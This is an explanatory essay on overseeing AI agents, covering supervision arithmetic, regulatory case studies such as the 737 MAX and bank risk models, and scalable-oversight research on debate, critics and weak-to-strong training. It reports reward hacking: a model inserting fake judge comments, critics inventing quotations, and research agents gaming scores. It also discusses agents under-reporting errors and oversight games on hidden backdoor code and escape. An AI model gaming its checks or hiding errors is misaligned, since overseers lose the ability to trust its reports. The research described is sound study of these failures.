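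| Agents | Exceptions per agent per hour | Minutes per exception | Span | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2 | 3 | 10 | about 3,300 |
| 60,000 | 2 | 3 | 10 | about 6,700 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 3 | 20 | about 1,600 |
| 30,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 20 | about 1,600 |
| 30,000 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 30,000 in the bottom layer alone |

The table assumes the same span at every level, which is optimistic because problems that reach the upper layers are harder and probably take longer. It also counts posts rather than people. If the agents run day and night, covering each post takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, so the 3,300 supervisory posts require about 14,000 people.

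Halving either the number of exceptions or the time each one takes roughly halves the number of supervisors needed. More reliable agents reduce the number of exceptions, and better tools or clearer explanations reduce the time. But if output per agent doubles every six months, the share of work that needs attention multiplied by the time per exception must halve every six months to keep the span at ten. If that came entirely from handling exceptions faster, one that takes three minutes today would have to take less than three seconds after three years. No person can understand a problem that quickly, so most of the improvement would have to come from agents needing help less often.

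### Errors that nobody reports

The number of exceptions can fall because agents make fewer mistakes or because they report fewer of the mistakes they make. A supervisor who sees only exceptions cannot tell which has happened.

Suppose each agent makes four errors an hour and reports two of them. A supervisor who can handle 20 reports an hour can oversee ten agents, and 20 errors an hour go unreported. If the agents start reporting only one error in four, the same supervisor can oversee 20 agents, and 60 errors an hour go unreported. The company's figures would show each supervisor as twice as productive.

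Management by exception therefore works only if subordinates recognize the problems they cannot solve and are willing to report them. In Garicano's model, workers always recognize such problems. Real workers sometimes don't, or they hide them, and an AI agent can likewise give a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. Adding AI supervisors does not solve this. If AI filled the two lowest layers in the example, 33 people could sit above 30,000 agents, but they would see only what 300 AI supervisors referred to them.

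Organizations have long used inspection and penalties to find what subordinates do not report. Inspection need not grow with the volume of work, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. If 2% of an agent's outputs are defective, a reviewer can estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, by checking about 750 outputs chosen at random. That number is almost the same whether the agent produces 100,000 outputs or ten million. Comparing the sample with the agent's own reports would also show how many errors it fails to mention.

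But a sample measures the error rate without removing the errors. If 2% of a million outputs are defective, that is 20,000 defects, and a sample of 750 will contain about 15 of them. The rest stay in use unless the company corrects their common cause. Sampling also tends to miss rare disasters. If one output in 100,000 would be catastrophic, a sample of 750 has less than a 1% chance of including one. Sampling works much better for tasks like sorting customer complaints, where mistakes are similar and each does little harm, than for tasks where a single mistake could be ruinous.

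Standards can go further by making every item easier to check. In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction appears as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so the totals have to match. Anyone can test this without knowing the business, and a computer can test it for millions of entries at almost no cost. The third bearing on a ship's chart works similarly. In both cases, people put their effort into designing the work so that certain mistakes would show up, instead of into each check. But a standard can only expose the mistakes it was designed for, so the books will still balance after a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist.

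## Have institutions supervised people who knew more than the supervisors?

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party has to rely on another who knows more and may want something else. A bookkeeper, for example, can invent a supplier and pocket the payments without the employer knowing. Similarly, a car owner can't tell whether the brakes need replacing or whether the mechanic did the work. The owner could solve this problem by learning to repair cars, but would then have no reason to hire a mechanic.

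Governments have supervised drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and banks for more than a century, even though these companies employ far more experts than their regulators do. Some of these arrangements have worked well for decades, and others have failed badly.

### How supervisors make up for missing knowledge

One way institutions reduce how much a supervisor needs to know is to put the burden of proof on the applicant. A drug maker, for example, must show that a drug is safe before selling it, so the regulator doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. The maker pays for the research, and the regulator only has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

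Separation of duties prevents one person from both doing something and approving it. If one clerk registers suppliers and another pays them, inventing a supplier takes two dishonest people. Adversarial procedure, as in a court, gives each side a reason to expose weak points in the other's case. A judge who knows little about engineering can learn a lot from two engineers who disagree, if both sides can afford good ones.

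In an audit, an outsider examines records after the event. Random inspection covers only a sample, but nobody knows in advance which items the inspector will open. Incident reporting relies on people to disclose their own errors and near misses, which they will do only if they expect to be worse off staying silent. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it, so they have a reason to use their own knowledge to prevent it. But liability takes effect only after the harm, and a bankrupt company can't pay damages.

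### When does cheating pay?

Audits, inspections and liability work largely by deterrence. A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose a company can save $1 million by skipping a safety test. The chance that it is caught is the share of companies that inspectors visit, multiplied by the chance that a visiting inspector recognizes the omission.

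| Companies inspected | Omissions that inspectors recognize | Probability of detection | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | over $20 million |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | over $10 million |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | over $10 million |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | over $200 million |

Training inspectors better can therefore substitute for inspecting more often. If inspectors understand very little, the penalty has to be so large that many companies could not pay it. The condition also treats the company as one person, but a manager may collect a bonus for saving the $1 million and leave before anyone discovers how it was saved.

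Deterrence does nothing about honest mistakes, and heavy penalties can make them worse by discouraging people from reporting them.

### Drug approval

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, in a poisonous chemical similar to antifreeze and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the elixir. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, but too late to prevent the deaths, which all came from those six gallons.

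The following year, according to an FDA overview, Congress passed a law that for the first time required companies to prove that new drugs were safe. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the agency moved from confiscating adulterated drugs toward evaluating new ones.

The best evidence that the burden of proof matters comes from thalidomide, a sedative that was popular in Europe around 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve it because she found the safety evidence inadequate and was worried about nerve damage. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States. Kelsey had not known about the birth defects, but she could refuse approval because she only had to see that the company had not proved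 the drug was safe.

Much still depended on her personally. Canada also required companies to submit evidence of safety, yet its officials approved the drug. Demanding proof also delays useful drugs, and deaths among patients still waiting for a treatment rarely cause a scandal.

### Airline safety

Flying has become much safer. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of 39, roughly halving every decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

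It is hard to tell how much of this is due to oversight. Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and the work of public agencies, and the figures do not separate their effects. Some of the technology was also adopted because of regulation. US airliners, for example, carry collision avoidance systems because Congress required them after a midair collision over California in 1986.

Comparing airline safety across countries gives a little evidence about oversight. In 2018–2022, the countries with the worst safety records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those with the best, although airlines everywhere buy most of their large jets from the same two manufacturers. Something besides aircraft design must matter a great deal. It could be oversight, but richer countries also have newer planes and better runways.

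The evidence on audits has a similar weakness. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Audits may make airlines safer, or well-run airlines may be more likely to seek them.

In aviation, accident investigation is the practice people praise most often. International rules require governments to investigate and report on accidents, but IATA found that they completed only 63% of reports as required for accidents between 2019 and 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, at 19%, and the highest accident rate. In other regions, higher completion rates didn't consistently go with fewer accidents. The former Soviet countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States completed the most reports, at 81%, yet their airlines had more accidents per flight than the world average. North Asia completed 67% and had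 the fewest accidents. These regional comparisons may miss most of the benefit of the reports, since airlines can learn from reports published in other regions.

In aviation, too, fear of punishment can discourage honest reporting. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses in the United States. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Being on the plane also gives pilots a reason to care about safety that few other supervised people have.

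### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf, which gives it access to expertise it lacks. Most aviation regulators do the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team drawn mainly from the regulators of ten countries and regions, concluded that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

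Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that any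 of them told the agency, and no rule required Boeing to share the result.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The people who checked Boeing's work for the FAA were on Boeing's payroll, so their duties were only formally separate from the company's. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA also had too few experts of its own to compensate. The office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the office's engineers had little experience with important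 technical aspects of the plane.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS, because a significant new system might have led the FAA to require simulator training for pilots. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if that happened. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million on this contract alone, and nearly $400 million or more if Southwest used all its options.

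The eventual penalty was far larger than the $400 million gain. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, and the grounding of the plane cost it many times more. A penalty of $2.5 billion would deter a company from pursuing that gain only if it saw at least a 16% chance of having to pay. Boeing's staff probably saw a much smaller chance because they did not expect the planes to crash, and a large penalty does not deter people who underestimate the danger they are creating.

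The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions about the lack of independence. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA still seriously misunderstood MCAS. Nobody can know whether government engineers doing all the work themselves would have caught the flaw. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer, so the shortage of independent experts probably mattered more than delegation itself.

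The case also shows how accident statistics can mislead. Barnett and Reig Torra place Indonesia and Ethiopia in the group of countries with the worst safety records, so the deaths count toward that group's record, although the certification failure happened in the United States.

### Banks' risk models

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans require more capital. Under international rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could estimate the risk with their own models once supervisors approved them. Many banks had over 100 models with thousands of parameters. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement, so the banks' own estimates determined how tightly the rules constrained them.

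Banks' models had already performed badly. Colliard (2015) cites Goldman Sachs, whose models implied that each of several losses in August 2007 should occur once in 10¹³⁵ years. But a bank may honestly believe in a bad model, so using one doesn't prove that it cheated.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. The banks moved their loans in stages to a new system that used these estimates to set capital requirements, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, the required capital for loans under the new system would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

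The banks seem to have known that loans in the new system were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them while reporting them as safer. Banks that were short of capital, and so had more to gain, underreported risk more. Risk estimates for existing loans did not fall when a bank moved them to the new system, which suggests that banks did not simply rewrite their numbers. The bias was stronger in loans made after the reform.

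This is the best causal evidence in any of the four cases, because it compares estimates for the same borrower. It does not show that internal models caused the financial crisis, since the data run from 2007 to 2012 and the rules were new when the crisis began. The evidence for the years just before the crisis is weaker. For example, *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) cites a finding by Begley and colleagues that banks with larger trading operations in early 2006 underreported risk more over the following years.

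Stricter requirements may not help. *Rational blinders* argues that if regulators simply demand more capital, more banks may adopt optimistic models to get around the rule. Under the deterrence condition, the stricter rule raises the gain from cheating without changing the probability of detection. *Banks Next Top Model* reports that underreporting rose by 50% after US regulators changed their rules to better capture trading risk.

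Behn and colleagues found the bias without examining how any of the models worked. They compared the models' predictions with each other and with what later happened, using data held by Germany's central bank. A supervisor could do the same, but would have to wait years for enough loans to default.

### When the devices worked

Drug makers and banks both supply the evidence that regulators use to judge them. A drug company with weak evidence cannot sell its product, but a bank whose evidence came from an optimistic model could lend more. Four conditions separate the successes from the failures reasonably well.

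| Condition | Drug approval | Airline operations | 737 MAX certification | Banks' risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated observation | Trials on many patients | Nearly 40 million flights a year | Few tests of a new system | Many loans, but defaults cluster in recessions |
| Survivable errors | Regulators can withdraw a drug | Each crash is a limited loss | The fleet shared one flaw | Many banks can fail together |
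| Penalties that matter | No sales without approval | Crews risk their own lives | Large, but remote | Low estimates saved money |
| Independent expertise | Government reviewers | Separate accident investigators | Too few FAA specialists | Supervisors faced too many models |

"Survivable" here means that the institution and the public can absorb the harm and correct its cause, even though the victims are still harmed. The conditions also have to hold at the same time. Banks make plenty of loans to learn from, but that did not help while nobody penalized low estimates. Four cases chosen with hindsight cannot show how often such supervision succeeds, and in the two successes, technology and training improved at the same time as oversight.

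### How fast do institutions respond?

Legislators can act quickly after a disaster. President Roosevelt signed the new drug law on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, became law in July 2002, about eight months after the energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor had earned about as much from consulting for the company as from checking its books. The act barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

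Both laws drew on earlier proposals. According to the FDA, the drug bill had been stalled in Congress for five years before the deaths. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) adds that the previous law, from 1906, was widely recognized as obsolete by the 1930s. In 2000, US financial regulators had tried to restrict auditors' consulting but settled for a weaker rule after the industry objected. The disasters created political support for ideas that experts had already worked out. Without that earlier work, eight months would probably not have been enough to pass either law.

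Rules usually arrive long after the technology. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States began to regulate civil aviation at the federal level in 1926. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, but Congress didn't pass a law requiring federal safety standards for cars until 1966. The starting dates are somewhat arbitrary, and earlier rules might have been bad, but both delays lasted decades. Even if a law took only eight months to pass, a workload that doubles every six months would grow to about two and a half times its size in that time.

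A new law also does not immediately create the capacity to enforce it. Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, 26 months after the first MAX crash. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the plane could return to service. Whistleblowers later told the committee that FAA oversight offices were still short of staff.

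### Can institutions learn before a disaster?

Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide shows that institutions can supervise people who know more than the supervisors, and so does aviation's routine collection of near-miss reports. Airlines pool reports of interference with satellite navigation, for instance, so regulators can see that the problem is growing without waiting for a crash. IATA's database shows that cases of false GPS signals rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025.

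They do need such warning signs, because disasters are too rare to learn from quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a new aircraft has no more than one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, airlines would have to fly it about 17 million times without a fatal accident. All the world's airlines take about five months to make that many flights, and a single new model would take years.

A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An inspector general's review, reported by HSToday, later found that the FAA's response was in line with its usual process for assessing risk. The second crash came three months after the estimate. The FAA grounded the plane three days after that crash,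 later than China, the European Union and Canada.

Boeing had an earlier warning. After a test flight in June 2016, one of the employees who represented the FAA raised concerns about how MCAS would respond to faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

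## Can AI help people check work they could not check alone?

The FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual had nobody to tell them what to look for. An AI assistant might help supervisors by reading everything they have no time to read and pointing out the passages that look wrong.

Suppose a water company wants to raise the level of a reservoir, and an AI agent has written a 400-page report concluding that the old dam can take the extra load. On page 212 the report uses the strength of new concrete instead of the strength engineers measured in the dam. An official who isn't an engineer has to decide whether to accept the report.

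### When is checking easier than producing?

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute. Computer scientists distinguish problems that a computer can solve quickly (P) from problems whose solutions it can check quickly (NP). *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the same distinction to supervision. People who cannot do a task can still supervise it if they can recognize a good result.

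No quick test covers the whole dam report. The official can accept it only if every important step is right, but one serious error is enough to send it back. Finding the error on page 212 is hard, but once somebody points it out, the official can compare two numbers and see that they differ.

Even then, the official doesn't know whether the dam is safe, because the old concrete might still be strong enough. Somebody has to redo the calculation to find out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in mathematics, where a judge who spots a flaw in the reasoning may have to solve the problem again to know whether the final answer is right. Other claims, such as whether a drug works, need an experiment. Whether the town below the dam should accept a small risk of flooding is a question of values, so there is no reference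 answer to check against.

### AI critics

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to summarize texts and to criticize summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. Reviewers with help took little extra time, and about the same share of their criticisms were valid (71% against 73%), so they had not simply accepted whatever the model suggested.

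That is a large improvement, but reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. If the work doubles every six months, finding two thirds more errors makes up for less than five months of growth. Critics can help people keep pace only if the critics continue to improve as the work gets harder to criticize.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but Saunders and colleagues found some evidence that the models' ability to criticize their own summaries grew even faster. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as putting lists in alphabetical order. The models were also better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw, with no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. A critic like that might rate the dam report as probably wrong but fail to direct the official to page 212.

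AI critics now do everyday work, such as reviewing proposed changes to Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a real gain. But the test used bugs that were already known, and the article gives no figure for false alarms.

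*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people check whether claims met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant made them faster and more accurate. They sometimes relied on it too much, but they caught most of its mistakes.

### Testing help against known answers

If the official cannot tell whether the report is right, they also cannot tell whether the critic helped. Researchers therefore need tasks where somebody else knows the answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without expert advice, and then the experts grade the result.

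In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simple version at Anthropic, using answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering either specialized exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit for the story. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out one person in each group who did far better unaided than the others.

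Sandwiching works only while experts outperform the model. Once the model outperforms them, researchers need another source of correct answers, which is one reason much of the later work uses mathematics.

### Breaking the work into parts

The official cannot check 400 pages but might manage one. Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a dispute can shrink to that size. Suppose one AI, Alice, states how many primes there are below a million, and another, Bob, disagrees. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks a half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

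Each round halves the number of steps left, so k rounds can narrow 2^k steps to one. Narrowing the dam report to one step would take nine rounds, as long as the official could see at each stage how the parts combine.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example. One AI writes a long piece of software, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the problem to a library the function uses, and then to which version of that library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems cooperate to find a point the judge can check, instead of competing to persuade the judge. This is meant to demand less of the judge.

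Like specialist reviewers, someone who checks one part at a time can miss a conflict between parts, such as two chapters of the dam report that assume different water levels.

### Debate before a judge

In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser equally. If Alice defends the dam report, Bob can win by pointing to page 212. Alice can reply that the new figure is justified, and Bob can attack that reply, until they reach a point the official can judge.

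The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training should make both AIs honest. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long time. Real debaters are not perfect, so the proof shows what debate could achieve in principle but doesn't establish how well it works in practice.

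"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea with a small image classifier as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The dishonest player had to name a false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest player won only 74% of the six-pixel games. Neither player could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater arguing in words can make false claims about the evidence.

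Experiments with written debates have had mixed results. Most early experiments used questions about a long story. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did find a benefit, using longer debates and judges who could not see the story but could question the debaters. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate such stories and back up their claims with quotations. With a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without one. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

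Debate is easier to judge when the debaters can quote from a story the judge cannot see, because a genuine quotation can settle the dispute. Results have been less consistent when the debaters have no such evidence. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

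*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden evidence. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known science and technology, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate and judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve among those who questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Irving and colleagues had worried that judges might believe whatever they want to hear, but this result suggests that debate can correct some people's mistaken judgments. However, judges chose between only two answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

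Judges' confidence helped show which verdicts to trust. Verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. The official could send the less certain cases to an engineer, but that would mean sending most of them.

Training an AI takes far more judgments than people can make, so developers often use AI judges. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

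### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate both to train a model and to judge it. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judge decided whether each answer was right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. For instance, it inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge gave higher and higher rewards while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

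Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. That matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

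The critic learned to exploit the judge too. With no word limit, it won almost every argument by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Limits of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced, but they would also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error in full.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can fail even if both AIs can tell that an argument is wrong. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that debaters with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents had no simple reply to. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice supports the dam report with 100 difficult calculations, one of them wrong, and neither AI can tell which. Bob can challenge only one, so he has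 a 1% chance of finding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. If Bob gives each calculation a 99% chance of being right, Alice can beat him only by showing that one of those figures is wrong, which she cannot do if she doesn't know where the error is.

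If the calculations are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or 37%, so Bob's small doubts undermine the conclusion. But they would undermine a correct report just as much. If Bob had given each calculation a 99.9% chance of being right instead of 99%, the chance that all were right would be 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a conclusion unstable when such a small difference changes its probability this much, and their method rejects it. Alice can win only with an argument that holds up under small changes in the estimates, for example by adding load tests whose results do not depend on any single calculation.

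Under these conditions, they prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. The drawback is that the method rejects some true conclusions. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The result is mathematical and does not show whether people and real AI systems would behave as it assumes.

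### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Critique, decomposition and debate are meant to improve the supervisor's judgment. Weak-to-strong training is meant to teach a stronger model the right lesson despite the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a junior inspector reads 10,000 old dam reports, labels each dam sound or unsound, and gets some wrong. A capable model trained on those labels might learn to predict the inspector's verdicts, mistakes included, or it might use what it has already learned about engineering to judge soundness better than the inspector does.

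Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model as the inspector. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

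where the student is the larger model trained on the small model's labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like supervising a chatbot. The experiment may also be too easy, because GPT-4 had already read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, and no such text exists for abilities that no human has. Future models may also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's.

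### AI agents that do the research

In April 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to nine Claude agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They had to train a model with four billion parameters, using labels from one with half a billion, to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

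The agents worked many more hours than the two researchers and could build on their code, so the comparison was uneven. Still, closing nearly the whole gap was remarkable. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and code, while another worked for mathematics but not code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could be noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to extract the larger model's own judgments.

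The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, which gave them the labels without help from the supervisor. Wen and colleagues conclude that people should test the agents' ideas on data the agents have never seen.

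Each agent costs about $22 an hour, so research on oversight could grow with computing power instead of with the number of trained researchers. That would remove one obstacle to keeping pace, but only for problems with a score. Somebody still has to design a score that rewards the right thing, and Wen and colleagues expect this design work to become the main bottleneck. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception, and that work also depends on how well the benchmarks measure those failures.

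### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success changes as the other system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

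where d is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when they are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 behind.

A model's rating in a game differs from its general ability. In three of the games, the overseer's rating rose more steeply with general ability than the opponent's did, so stronger assistants would help. In the fourth, which involved hiding harmful code, the opponent's rating rose more steeply, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write harmful code that worked.

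A weak overseer might also supervise a slightly stronger AI, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer a 400-point Elo advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each player's rating in the game rises one point for every point of general ability. Overseeing an opponent 400 points more capable in a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 58% of the time (76% × 76%), but four steps of 100 points succeed only 52% of the time, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

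Engels and colleagues calculated how well the best chain would do in each game when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot harmful code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

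Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The games are much simpler than real supervision, the opponents deceived only because the researchers told them to, and no humans took part, so the percentages are of little use for judging the real risk. The model mainly shows that a chain of AI overseers does not automatically overcome a large capability gap, and that much depends on whether assistants get better at checking faster than other systems get better at evading checks.

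### Checkers that share the worker's mistakes

All these methods use AI to check AI, so the assistant may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If both were trained on engineering textbooks that ignore how concrete ages, the assistant will miss that omission in the system's work.

If each checker independently misses a random 10% of errors, a few checkers together will catch nearly all of them. But if every checker also shares a blind spot that covers 5% of errors, adding more checkers won't catch those.

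| Number of checkers | Errors missed, no shared blind spot | Errors missed, 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | almost none | 5% |

Adding more checkers after the second catches few additional errors. A company that assumed that checkers miss errors independently would expect three of them to miss one error in 1,000, but they actually miss one in 20.

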